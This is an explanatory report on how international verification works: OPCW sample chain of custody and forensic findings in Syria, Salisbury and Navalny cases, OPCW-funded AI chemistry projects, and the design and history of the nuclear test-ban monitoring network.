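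The Director-General welcomed the report in March 2026 as relevant and up to date, but the board had yet to adopt it formally and he had yet to endorse it. The board's next session was due from 5 to 8 May (OPCW (2025)). He usually gives his formal view in a written response after a session. In June 2025, for instance, the OPCW issued his response to that April's session. The OPCW also devoted its annual Seoul workshop on the peaceful uses of chemistry to AI for the first time in June 2026, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

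### Four small research projects

The OPCW has also paid others to try out AI for its purposes. It launched an AI Research Challenge in July 2024 with €260,000, enough for four awards of up to €65,000 for a year's work (OPCW (2024)). Advisory board members and secretariat staff judged the proposals. Few people know both fields, and one member of a winning team also sat on the advisory board.

Two of the projects deal with identification. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory set out to find distinctive signatures in existing mass spectrometry data, which would help chemists compare samples of warfare agents. The Dutch research organisation TNO took on *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), which also aims to extract clues to a chemical's origin.

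The other two projects are attempts to predict how chemicals behave. The Korea Military Academy's project, *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025), covers the broad chemical family that includes nerve agents. Vapour pressure indicates how readily a substance evaporates, so better figures would help field teams judge the danger before they arrive. The University of Alberta's project, *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), is meant to produce a reference library for identifying known and unknown agents.

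The teams had until the end of 2025 to submit their final reports, and the secretariat would then consider which ideas to pursue. A predicted library could cover far more chemicals than laboratories will ever make and measure, but a match with a prediction is weaker evidence than a match with a real specimen. The reference database already accepts some calculated retention indices when no measured one is available. The contributor must explain the method, estimate the uncertainty, and do the same calculation for at least three similar chemicals whose retention indices are already in the database.

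## How a disputed sample is analysed: Syria, Salisbury and later cases

A government accused of using a chemical weapon can claim that someone swapped, contaminated or misread the sample. The OPCW's procedure for real samples is meant to rule out all three. The secretariat described it in detail in *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003), after a rehearsal early that year.

### From the site to The Hague

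For the rehearsal, a defence laboratory in Singapore prepared an organic liquid to stand in for an inspection sample. The OPCW's team leader flew there, obtained the Director-General's approval to send the liquid abroad, split it into several vials, and sealed and packed them. Splitting lets several laboratories analyse the same material separately and leaves a reserve in case a government disputes the result. Five vials reached the OPCW's laboratory, which sent three out for analysis and locked two in its archive. In routine inspections, inspectors split a sample into eight portions, according to an OPCW overview of sampling.

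The container travelled under fibre-optic seals, which show whether anyone has opened it. An OPCW escort keeps the documents, so the courier company never needs access to the contents. When the container arrived, laboratory staff checked the seals and the weight of the samples, because a change could mean a leak or a substitution. A sample's chain of custody is the written record of who held it, where and under what seal. Under the UN's guidelines for investigations, UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, investigators must maintain this record until they destroy the sample.

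Transport was the least reliable part of the exercise. Airlines, and even individual pilots, may refuse to carry such samples. The team found no cargo flight from Singapore to the Netherlands and had to go through Luxembourg. A missing airport clearance then delayed the American laboratory's container by three days. With a real sample, such delays would give an unstable chemical more time to break down. The exercise also showed that physical security was weak at the OPCW's old laboratory in Rijswijk, which would have needed guards around the clock in a real case.

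### Three vials that look alike

Before the sample left Singapore, the team leader described the liquid to the OPCW's laboratory over a secure telephone line. Staff there prepared control samples, which contained a known amount of a relevant chemical in similar material, and blanks, which contained similar material without any such chemical. They checked both with three analytical techniques and made them indistinguishable from the real sample. Each outside laboratory received three vials, containing the real sample, a control and a blank, without knowing which was which.

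A laboratory that misses the chemical in the control sample has a problem with its equipment, method or staff. One that finds something in the blank may have contaminated its instruments or read too much into a faint signal. Because the vials look alike, analysts cannot take extra care with the ones the OPCW will check. Cheating is also risky, since a laboratory that wanted to invent or hide a finding would have to guess which vial came from the site. These hidden checks in every real case partly make up for the advance notice that laboratories get of the official proficiency tests.

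Laboratories in Britain, South Africa and the United States had 14 days to report. All three identified the chemical in the control sample, reported nothing in the blank, and found the same scheduled chemical in the "authentic" sample. One found a second scheduled chemical in the "authentic" sample after heavily concentrating the liquid, so careful laboratories can differ on traces even when they agree on the main finding. The OPCW's laboratory compared the reports using its proficiency test criteria. It had also re-analysed a control sample and a blank five days after dispatch.

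More recent slides by Atas show the same arrangement. The OPCW gives the samples new codes, then sends them, along with a control sample and a blank, to two designated laboratories. A mistake or bias at one laboratory would show up as a disagreement between their results.

The secretariat writes its own report from the results. It does not give states the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal which laboratories did the work. Anonymity protects the chemists from pressure, but it makes governments rely on the secretariat's account, whereas the CTBTO gives its members the raw data.

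### Salisbury and the control sample

On 4 March 2018 a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer, Nick Bailey, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory identified it as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. Britain asked the OPCW to check this independently. An OPCW team collected its own samples and sent them to four designated laboratories. All four detected the agent, according to the UK delegation's statement, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*.

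On 14 April Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Moscow had obtained confidential results from the Swiss laboratory in Spiez. PBS reported him as saying that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent, and one of its precursors. He said that NATO countries had held BZ in their arsenals and that Russia had never developed it. If he was right, the OPCW had concealed a result that pointed away from Moscow.

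Four days later the Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council that the precursor, known as 3Q, came from the control sample, where the OPCW's own laboratory had put it. Two laboratories had correctly reported finding it, and no laboratory had identified any other chemical in the samples from Salisbury. This explanation fits the normal procedure, which requires laboratories to report on the control sample as well as the real one. Someone who saw the report without knowing which vial was the control could easily mistake the result for evidence from the scene, or present it that way.

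The secrecy that was supposed to protect the Spiez laboratory made the claim harder to answer in public. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes the laboratory's spokesman as saying that its contract with the OPCW prevented it from confirming or denying anything.

The laboratories also found that the agent was very pure. Britain inferred that a highly sophisticated laboratory had made it, and blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW, however, had confirmed only the identity of the chemical. Purity is some evidence of the maker's skill and equipment, but it cannot identify who brought the agent to Salisbury.

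On 30 June the same chemical poisoned Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley in nearby Amesbury, and Sturgess died on 8 July (McLeish, in *The Skripal case*). The OPCW obtained a nearly intact sample there, 97 to 98 per cent of which was the agent (OPCW (2018)). But its experts could not establish whether the agent in Salisbury and Amesbury came from the same batch, because the Salisbury samples had been exposed to moisture and weather, which change the impurities that chemists would need to compare.

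### Tracing sarin through its impurities

Five years earlier, on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin had hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs around Damascus. The United Nations led the investigation, with experts from the OPCW, because Syria had not yet joined the Convention. The team collected 30 samples in three towns, according to Syria Direct's *Excerpts from the UN’s chemical weapons report* (2013), and also tested hair, blood and urine. Sarin was found in 85 per cent of the blood samples (RFE/RL), and also in the rockets.

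The UN team had no mandate to name a culprit. Britain, France and the United States said that its report left no doubt about the Syrian government's responsibility, but that was their own conclusion from the evidence.

Investigators of the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017 could compare the sarin with samples of one of Syria's own ingredients, DF (methylphosphonyl difluoride). Syria had given up its declared weapons in 2014, and the OPCW had kept samples of the DF before the rest was destroyed. Syria used a two-part method, in which DF is mixed with other chemicals to make sarin.

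Each step in making a chemical agent leaves by-products, some of which survive into the next step or react to form new impurities. A chemist can therefore use the impurities in the finished agent to work out how its ingredients were made. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes how a designated laboratory did this for Khan Shaykhun. The UN Security Council had created the Mechanism in 2015 to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

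The laboratory analysed five samples of Syrian DF. All five contained an impurity that the Mechanism called phosphorus hexafluoride, or PF6, and so did the samples from the crater at Khan Shaykhun and its surroundings. In experiments, the chemists found that PF6 forms when DF is made with hydrogen fluoride, but not when it is made with another common ingredient or stored for a long time. Distillation does not remove PF6.

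Two of the five Syrian samples also contained phosphorus oxychloride. When the chemists made sarin from DF with this impurity, they obtained two further groups of by-products, isopropyl phosphates and isopropyl phosphorofluoridates. Samples from Khan Shaykhun contained both. The Mechanism concluded that the DF had very likely come from Syria's stockpile. The use of hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous, corrosive gas, also suggested production in a chemical plant rather than an improvised workshop.

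*The End of OPCW-UN mechanism. What Stands Behind the Russian “No”?*, an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, objects that any stockpile made by a similar process could contain the same markers. This is a reasonable criticism of relying on PF6 alone, which shows how the material was produced but not which country produced it. The combination of markers is much more specific. Still, the Mechanism said only that it believed the markers to be unique, and the comparison in its report covers only Syrian DF. Including samples from other countries' programmes would have made the test stronger.

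#### Who dropped it?

Even a perfect match could not show who released the sarin, as the Mechanism itself stated, because a rebel group might have stolen Syrian DF. Syria, which had supplied its own materials to the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, did not deny that sarin was present. It argued that someone had set off a small explosive charge on the ground beside a 25-litre container of the agent.

The Mechanism therefore turned to the crater, and explosives experts studied photographs and videos of it. They found too little damage nearby for a charge to have exploded on the ground, and a metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes. They judged that a heavy object had struck at high speed, probably a thin-walled bomb filled with liquid. A filler cap in the crater matched those on Syrian chemical bombs, and Syrian aircraft had been close enough to drop one. The Mechanism said it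 was confident that the Syrian government was responsible.

The evidence had gaps. Investigators never visited the town, where fighting continued and someone had filled the crater with concrete. Unidentified people had recovered the bomb fragments, with no chain of custody. One victim's urine contained a breakdown product of sarin, but their blood tested negative. Medical experts called this combination impossible, and it probably resulted from contamination during sampling. Hospital records listed 57 patients as admitted before the attack. The Mechanism did not investigate whether staging or poor record-keeping in the chaos explained this. It judged that none of these irregularities overturned its conclusion. It also had no specific information confirming that an aircraft from the suspected airbase had attacked the town.

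In another case in the same report, the Mechanism attributed a sulphur mustard attack at the village of Umm Hawsh in September 2016 to Islamic State. Blood tests had shown that sulphur mustard injured the two victims. The Mechanism identified the attacker from the direction of the mortar shells and their range of one to two kilometres. Only Islamic State and the Kurdish-led force holding the village could have fired from that distance. Islamic State held the ground from which the shells seemed to have come, and it had used sulphur mustard before.

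Syria and Russia accused the Mechanism of bias. Russia ended it with a veto in the Security Council (Al-Bab, 2020). The OPCW's members then gave the task of identifying perpetrators to the organisation's own Investigation and Identification Team.

### The dispute over Douma

Chlorine is harder to prove than sarin because it has many lawful uses and the gas soon disperses. The chlorinated compounds it leaves in wood or concrete can also come from other sources, including household bleach. By July 2023 the Fact-Finding Mission had examined 73 alleged uses of chemical weapons in Syria and found that 20 had happened or were likely to have happened. Despite the difficulty of proof, fourteen of these involved chlorine, while three involved sarin and three mustard agent (OPCW (2023)).

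On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. An OPCW team was in Damascus by 15 April, but could not enter Douma for almost a week because of security risks, including unexploded munitions (OPCW (2018)). The team examined two yellow gas cylinders, one at a hole in a roof terrace and the other on a bed in a top-floor flat. In its final report, in March 2019, the Fact-Finding Mission ruled out nerve agents but found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine, probably chlorine gas.

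Two OPCW inspectors disagreed, and documents with their objections began to leak in May 2019. Ian Henderson, an engineer, had compared the condition of the cylinders with the damage to the buildings. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would mean the scene was staged.

Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had worked on the interim report, objected to how the OPCW edited it. He argued that the chlorinated compounds were present only in trace amounts, which did not justify a firm claim about chlorine gas. He also complained that the OPCW had left out the opinion of toxicologists, who had told the team in June 2018 that the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine.

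In February 2020 the OPCW published an inquiry into the leaks, which found that both men had breached their duty of confidentiality. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, said that Henderson had assisted the Fact-Finding Mission but had never been a member of it, and that Whelan had left the OPCW before most of the analysis was done. Both men disputed this account of their roles. On the technical question, the OPCW replied that the mission had later consulted three independent experts on the cylinders, and that their work supported the mission's conclusion.

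Only this last reply addresses Henderson's argument, because a breach of confidentiality does not affect whether an engineering calculation is correct. The OPCW would have done better to publish the disagreement, with its reasons for rejecting Henderson's argument. Instead, the public learned of the disagreement from leaks, which made the organisation appear to have something to hide.

The Investigation and Identification Team took up the case again and published its findings in January 2023. It reviewed 70 environmental and biomedical samples and 66 witness statements, simulated the cylinders' fall and modelled how gas would have spread. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, controlled by the elite Tiger Forces, had dropped the two cylinders. Gas from one cylinder killed 43 people whom the team could name. The team also investigated the suggestion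 that someone had staged the attack and found no concrete information to support it.

This report is stronger evidence than the 2019 report because the team examined the competing explanation directly and with more material. But it was not an outside review, because the team belonged to the organisation whose earlier finding was in dispute. Russia and Syria's government at the time rejected the report.

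After Assad's government fell, the new Syrian authorities gave the team access and original documents. In January 2026 the team published its fifth report, on a chlorine attack in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. The team again found reasonable grounds to believe that a helicopter under the Tiger Forces' control had dropped a yellow cylinder, this time onto a cave system, and that 35 people were injured. OPCW (2026) explains that the team is not a court and cannot make a final finding that a state has broken the Convention.

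Some evidence has been lost despite this cooperation. Also in January 2026, inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them the cylinders were gone, and said the next day that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders. Syria opened an investigation.

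### Navalny in 2020 and 2024

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020 and was flown to Berlin for treatment. German military chemists identified a Novichok-type nerve agent, and Germany asked the OPCW for help. On 6 September an OPCW team took blood and urine samples from Navalny in hospital and sent them to designated laboratories. In October the OPCW reported that the laboratories had found a Novichok-type agent. It was similar in structure to the Novichoks that states had added to the Convention's schedules after Salisbury, but was not itself listed. The Convention still prohibited its use as a poison, because it covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people. Russia denied poisoning him.

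Navalny died in a Russian penal colony on 16 February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that they had found epibatidine, a toxin first discovered in a South American frog, in samples from his remains. Chemists can also synthesise it. The European Union (2026) described the toxin's presence as "conclusively confirmed" but poisoning as the "highly likely" cause of death. The difference in wording is appropriate because samples alone can establish the presence of a toxin more firmly than the cause of a death.

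Russia's representative at the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, suggested that someone in the West had added the toxin to the samples, but he offered no evidence. He also complained that the five governments had not explained how they obtained the samples, according to TASS's *Russia's permanent OPCW rep suggests West falsified Navalny results*. The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения* reports that Navalny's family had taken the samples out of Russia.

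The custody question is harder to answer than it was in 2020, when the OPCW collected the samples itself. Agreement among five countries makes laboratory error unlikely but cannot show what happened to the samples before they reached the laboratories. Russia also argued that toxins belong under the separate treaty on biological weapons. Arias rejected this argument because using a toxin to kill breaks the Convention, whether the toxin comes from a frog or a laboratory, and both treaties can apply. In July 2026 Britain sanctioned nine Russian people and organisations over the development of chemical weapons (ABC News' *UK sanctions Russian labs and people over chemical weapons* (2026)).

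### Tear gas in Ukraine

By March 2026 the OPCW had made three technical assistance visits to Ukraine and confirmed several times that battlefield samples contained the riot control agent CS. The samples from the first visit, after the 2024 incident in the Dnipropetrovsk region, were a grenade shell and two portions of soil from a trench. The team had not seen Ukraine collect them, so it had to check the chain of custody through records and interviews. Some delegations questioned this method at the conference of member states that November, and Arias defended it in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024).

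Finding CS also does little to identify who used it, because police forces in many countries stock it. CBW Magazine (2025) reported that Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in 2025 they had evidence of widespread Russian use of banned chemicals along the front. Such evidence can point to a perpetrator, but outsiders cannot examine it as they could a published laboratory result. Russia makes accusations of its own, and in July 2025 it also asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit. Eight months later, Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the legal and technical terms.

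Arias told the Executive Council in March 2026 that member states would have to decide, case by case, whether the OPCW could set up a system to identify perpetrators outside Syria. He also said the secretariat could not act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war and had received no sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

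## How the test-ban monitoring network was designed, tried out and built

The test-ban network's sensors record all the time, whereas the OPCW's investigators have to wait for a request. Scientists from East and West agreed on the outline of such a network in August 1958, but the treaty that set one up did not open for signature until 1996. For much of that time, governments disagreed about whether instruments could distinguish a small nuclear explosion from an earthquake.

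### Earthquake or explosion?

On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device, code-named Rainier, under the Nevada desert. It was the first underground test from which no radioactive products escaped. Distant observers can detect an explosion in the atmosphere by its fallout, sound and radio waves, but they can detect a contained underground explosion only by the seismic waves it sends through the rock. Earthquakes also produce seismic waves, and about ten a day are as strong as Rainier, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early negotiations.

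The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that no seismic station more than 400 kilometres away had detected the Rainier nuclear test. After seismologists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had picked up many signals of similar size that day, and nobody could have told from that recording alone which came from the bomb. Seismologists need arrival times from several stations to locate an event, and they first have to work out which signals came from the same event.

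In July 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to monitor a test ban. They accepted only one method of telling explosions from earthquakes, which used the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. Western experts noted that anyone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires at a station, so they refused to rely on stations run by the state under suspicion. The method also turned out to be unreliable because the first movement is often too faint to distinguish from background noise.

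The conference recommended a British design for up to 170 control posts on land, each with about ten seismic instruments. The British expected it to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of 5 kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

American estimates soon became much more pessimistic. After more tests in Nevada in October 1958, US officials said that the proposed network could achieve 90 per cent only for events above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a 5-kiloton explosion, 100 to 500 of them in the Soviet Union and China.

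Albert Latter, of the RAND Corporation, then presented the theory of decoupling. He calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could make the seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money working out how to break it.

#### A magnitude is not a yield

In 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests that produced a body-wave magnitude (mb) of 4.75 or more. Negotiators had to convert magnitude into explosive yield to know what this limit would allow. The table converts the proposed limit into yield (Y, in kilotons) with the formula that Romney seems to have used and two that seismologists published much later.

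| Formula | Yield at mb 4.75 |
|---|---|
| US estimate, 1960: mb = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, published 1981: mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | about 10 kilotons |
| Main Soviet test site, published 1992: mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | about 2.5 kilotons |

The same explosion produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan than in Nevada, because the rock around the bomb and along the waves' path differs. The limit would therefore have allowed the United States about four times the yield that it allowed the Soviet Union.

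An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia. They reported that it had shaken the ground as much as a 5-kiloton explosion would have under Rainier's conditions. Latter did not accept the claim because the Soviet side had supplied no details to confirm it. Richards and Zavales now consider it about right. Better data would have helped in 1960, and so would a way for each side to check the other's data.

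### Three inspections or seven

Because seismologists could not explain every tremor, the talks turned into bargaining over how many of them foreign inspectors could investigate on Soviet territory each year. In 1961 the United States wanted 20 inspections and the Soviet Union offered three. Fearing espionage, the Soviet Union then withdrew its offer. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he might accept two or three (IAEA).

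By April 1963 the United States and Britain had come down to seven inspections. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between his three and their seven "should not be impossible to resolve", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). But Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first, believing the rest would follow, while they wanted to settle how an inspection would work first. There may also have been a misunderstanding about the number. The State Department instructed its ambassador to say, if the question came up, that the United States had never meant to suggest it would accept only two to four.

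The fall from 20 inspections to seven had some scientific basis. Better records showed that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75, compared with earlier estimates of 100. By 1962 American experts expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events of that size a year. But seismologists could not show that seven inspections were enough and three too few. That depended on how much risk of undetected cheating a government would tolerate, and Kennedy's own administration disagreed about it (State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*). Richards and Zavales criticise the early talks for asking technical experts to settle a political question.

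In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

#### The method that came too late

While the talks were failing, seismologists were finding a much better way to recognise an explosion. Seismic body waves travel through the Earth's interior, and surface waves travel along the ground. An underground explosion produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake with equally strong body waves. One American explosion in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had about 6.1. Magnitude scales are logarithmic, so the earthquake's surface waves would have been more than 100 times larger. The average difference is smaller, but in Nevada it was about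 sixfold, which was still enough to separate explosions from earthquakes.

Depth and location also narrowed down which events might be explosions. Of events with a body-wave magnitude of 4.5 or more, 90 per cent were either deeper than 30 kilometres, far below where anyone could place a bomb, or more than 25 kilometres out to sea. Surface waves could identify the remaining 10 per cent.

By the late 1960s seismologists could do what American negotiators had demanded in 1963. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be ambiguous, but the actual number turned out to be about zero. The negotiators could not have known this, since the experts at Geneva in 1958 had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. But the negotiators' failure led governments to pay for the missing science. Before 1960, American seismology received about $0.7 million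 a year in national support. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the United States spent on that scale. The spending included about 125 standardised stations around the world, whose earthquake records also helped to establish the theory of plate tectonics.

### A group that kept meeting

In 1973 seismologists met again at the disarmament conference in Geneva to present their national papers. Two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a permanent group with a political mandate, according to *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), a former Italian delegate. Sweden proposed one, and on 22 July 1976 the conference created the Group of Scientific Experts.

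The conference asked the group to specify an international monitoring system. The group had to choose a global network from existing seismic stations and those states planned to build, work out how to send the data quickly, and describe the centres that would receive and analyse it, including the cost. *Process Toward a World Free of Nuclear Weapons* points out that treaty negotiations had not yet begun. The experts could therefore work on the instruments without having to defend a government's position on inspections.

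Experts from 27 countries, including both superpowers, both German states, India and Pakistan, attended at least one of the first four sessions. Romania was the only Warsaw Pact member at the first session, but the Soviet Union joined soon afterwards, and China had an expert in the group by 1986. Both chairmen came from neutral Sweden, and the scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, came from Norway, a NATO member. An American delegate, Donald Springer, invited everyone to a reception at his hotel once every session.

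The group lasted for 20 years, through some of the worst periods of the Cold War. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019), which proposes a similar body, credits the group with helping to keep the idea of a comprehensive ban alive when there was little or no political appetite for one. Unlike the 1958 experts, the group also built its proposals on a small scale and tried them out.

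### Three technical tests

#### 1984: numbers by telex

In the late 1970s the group divided seismic data into two levels. Level I was a short summary of each signal, including its arrival time, size and frequency. Level II was the recording itself, or waveform, which a station would send only on request and for events of special interest. The division suited the technology of the day, because analysts measured the recordings by eye. A national centre then sent the results by telex at 80 bits per second over weather-service circuits.

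The group tried out this system in 1984. Thirty-seven countries sent in Level I data, and experimental centres in Washington, Moscow and Stockholm used it to calculate where and when each event had happened. The governments involved disagreed on most other questions of nuclear policy, but they approved an account of the results by consensus, and the group submitted it to the Conference on Disarmament.

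The design seriously limited the centres' ability to check a station's figures. If the figures did not fit with those from other stations, staff had to either trust the summary or request the waveform and wait for it before they could see whether the analyst had misread it. In 1988 the group told the Conference on Disarmament that it was drafting a more modern system, in which stations would quickly exchange waveforms as well as summaries. It also planned a second large test.

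#### 1991: waveforms and an earthquake

After a rehearsal with 24 countries (Conference on Disarmament (1991)), the second test began on 22 April 1991. It involved 34 countries and 60 stations (Conference on Disarmament). The stations sent both levels of data over faster links, including satellites, to centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. They sent up to 3.1 megabytes a day, which was a lot for 1991. IRIS, an American archive of seismic data, lists 3,000 events from the 42 days of recording.

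A week into the test, on 29 April, a strong earthquake struck the Caucasus. Seismologists recorded 114 aftershocks that day and 360 by the end of May, which put a considerable load on the national centres and all four international ones, according to Ringdal and Kvaerna (1993). The timing was useful for the experiment because an explosion hidden among hundreds of aftershocks would be hard to find, and a monitoring system has to cope with such conditions.

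#### 1995: a prototype that never shut down

For the third test, the group replaced the four centres with a single one in Arlington and planned a network of 58 primary stations, which would send data continuously, and 93 auxiliary stations. Full operation began on 1 January 1995, a year after formal treaty negotiations opened in Geneva.

*Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal 1996) reviewed the first year. By then 45 countries were supplying data from 42 primary and 85 auxiliary stations. A single centre had proved able to collect, analyse and distribute the data on time, though it handled about ten times as much as any existing seismic monitoring system. Where the network had enough stations, it detected and located events about as well as theory predicted.

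Ringdal had helped to design the system he was assessing, but he was frank about its problems. Recruiting countries had taken much longer than expected and often required money or technical help from another state. The stations were unevenly spread, so many of his conclusions held only for some regions, and some communication links were inadequate. The centre needed duplicates of its key equipment to avoid losing data, and the procedures for proving that data were genuine still needed work.

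The network also had trouble locating events precisely. The group wanted to place any event on land within an area of 1,000 square kilometres, but seismic waves travel at different speeds under different regions. In 1961 these differences led American seismologists to calculate a depth of about 130 kilometres for one of their own tests in New Mexico, which was actually 350 metres underground. The calculated depth would have made it an earthquake. Analysts can correct for such differences using records of events whose true locations they know. From 1999 Ringdal led an international effort to work out these corrections for the treaty's network. Specialists from about 20 countries met every year for five years (NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute).

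### How the test became the treaty's network

The planners of the third test had already done much of the seismic network's design for the negotiators. Most of the primary stations the negotiators were considering in January 1996 were already part of the test. The planners also drafted the recommendation on auxiliary stations, which the full group discussed at the end of 1995 (Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995), in *Recommendation on Auxiliary Seismic Stations for the IMS Network*). The treaty set the network at 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations.

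The Arlington centre kept running after the treaty opened for signature. It started with seismic data, later added the other sensor types, and eventually received data from more than 200 facilities. By the time it stopped in February 2000, it had listed 99,212 events, or more than 50 a day, in bulletins that analysts had checked. Visiting scientists from many countries helped run it. The CTBTO's new data centre in Vienna received the Arlington software in stages until early 2002. Many of the group's members also joined the Vienna staff or the committee of government experts that oversees verification.

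As a result, the new secretariat started with a working prototype and people who had spent years learning how to run one. Governments had paid for much of this with no assurance that there would ever be a treaty.

### Four kinds of sensor

The network has three kinds of sensor besides seismometers. The CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map* lists the number and purpose of each type of station.

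**Seismic stations** (170) measure waves in the ground and are used mainly to detect underground explosions. The primary stations transmit continuously, and they determine how small an event the network can detect. Auxiliary stations also record continuously, but they send data only when the centre requests a particular period to help characterise an event the primary stations have found. The most valuable primary stations are arrays of sensors placed some distance apart. Analysts combine the sensors' recordings to suppress local noise and estimate where a wave came from. Richards and Zavales expected the full primary network to detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, which is much better than anyone promised in 1958.

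**Hydroacoustic stations** (11) pick up the sound of underwater explosions. Sound travels so far in water that a few stations can cover most of the world's seas. Some use microphones moored in the sea and connected to an island by cable. Others are seismic stations near a coast, where sound from the ocean turns into vibrations in the ground.

**Infrasound stations** (60) detect inaudibly low sound, mainly to catch explosions in the atmosphere. Volcanoes and meteors produce infrasound too.

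The 80 **radionuclide stations** monitor the air for radioactive material from atmospheric explosions, or from underground or underwater explosions that have leaked. They draw air through a filter and measure the radiation from the particles that stick to it. Forty of them are also meant to have equipment for detecting noble gases, chiefly xenon. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so it can escape through cracks in rock that would trap particles. The 16 laboratories analyse samples from the stations in more detail.

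Radionuclide stations supply the proof that an explosion was nuclear, but only once the wind has carried material from it to them. Reactors and other civilian sources also release xenon, which makes xenon from an explosion harder to identify. This background level varies a great deal, and the CTBTO has been studying it since 2008. In 2025 it was running three transportable xenon detectors in Japan as part of that work.

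### How a station qualifies

An IMS station counts as installed once it has been built and equipped. It is then tested. To be certified, it must meet all the CTBTO's technical specifications and performance criteria, according to the organization's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The CTBTO reviews the certification after a major repair or a change of equipment that could affect the station's data. In 2025 it certified one new station, an infrasound station in China, and renewed the status of ten other stations and one noble gas system.

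Certification therefore concerns the equipment, while the OPCW's designation concerns the people who analyse a sample. Certification does not guarantee that a station is still working. In 2025 the CTBTO had to make 18 urgent purchases for stations that could no longer serve their purpose or might soon be unable to. Regular checks partly make up for this limitation. Every year, station operators help the CTBTO calibrate the seismic and infrasound stations by comparing each instrument's response with a known reference.

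#### Proving that the data are genuine

Host countries operate many of the stations, so the suspicion that Western experts voiced in 1958 still applies. A government might alter a recording before it reaches Vienna. The CTBTO guards against this by authenticating the data at every station, where a computer with standard software prepares the data for transmission. It pays for authentication even at auxiliary stations, where the host countries are responsible for nearly all other costs (CTBTO).

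The usual technique for authenticating data is a digital signature. The computer uses a secret key to calculate a code from each block of data and sends the code with the data. The recipient checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone has changed the data on the way, even slightly, the check fails.

A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before the computer signed the data. If someone swapped the wires on a sensor, as the experts feared in 1958, the station would still sign the false recording. Calibration might expose the tampering. Neighbouring stations would too, because a false signal from one country would not fit with genuine ones from several others. Having many stations therefore protects against fraud and also helps detect fainter events.

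Authentication also cannot make a government send data. In August 2019, four Russian radionuclide stations stopped transmitting within five days of a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range. Russian operators reported a technical fault at the first two to stop, and the data later resumed. Other countries could see that the data had stopped, but they could not tell why from the gap alone.

### The network at the end of 2025

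The table combines the CTBTO's station count on 31 December 2025 with data availability in 2024. Data availability is the share of expected data that a station delivers, averaged over the certified stations of each type.

| Type | Planned | Certified | Installed, not certified | Not installed | Data availability, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | 45 | 1 | 4 | 87.8% |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | 110 | 7 | 3 | 84.1% |
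| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 84.5% |
| Infrasound | 60 | 54 | 0 | 6 | 97.5% |
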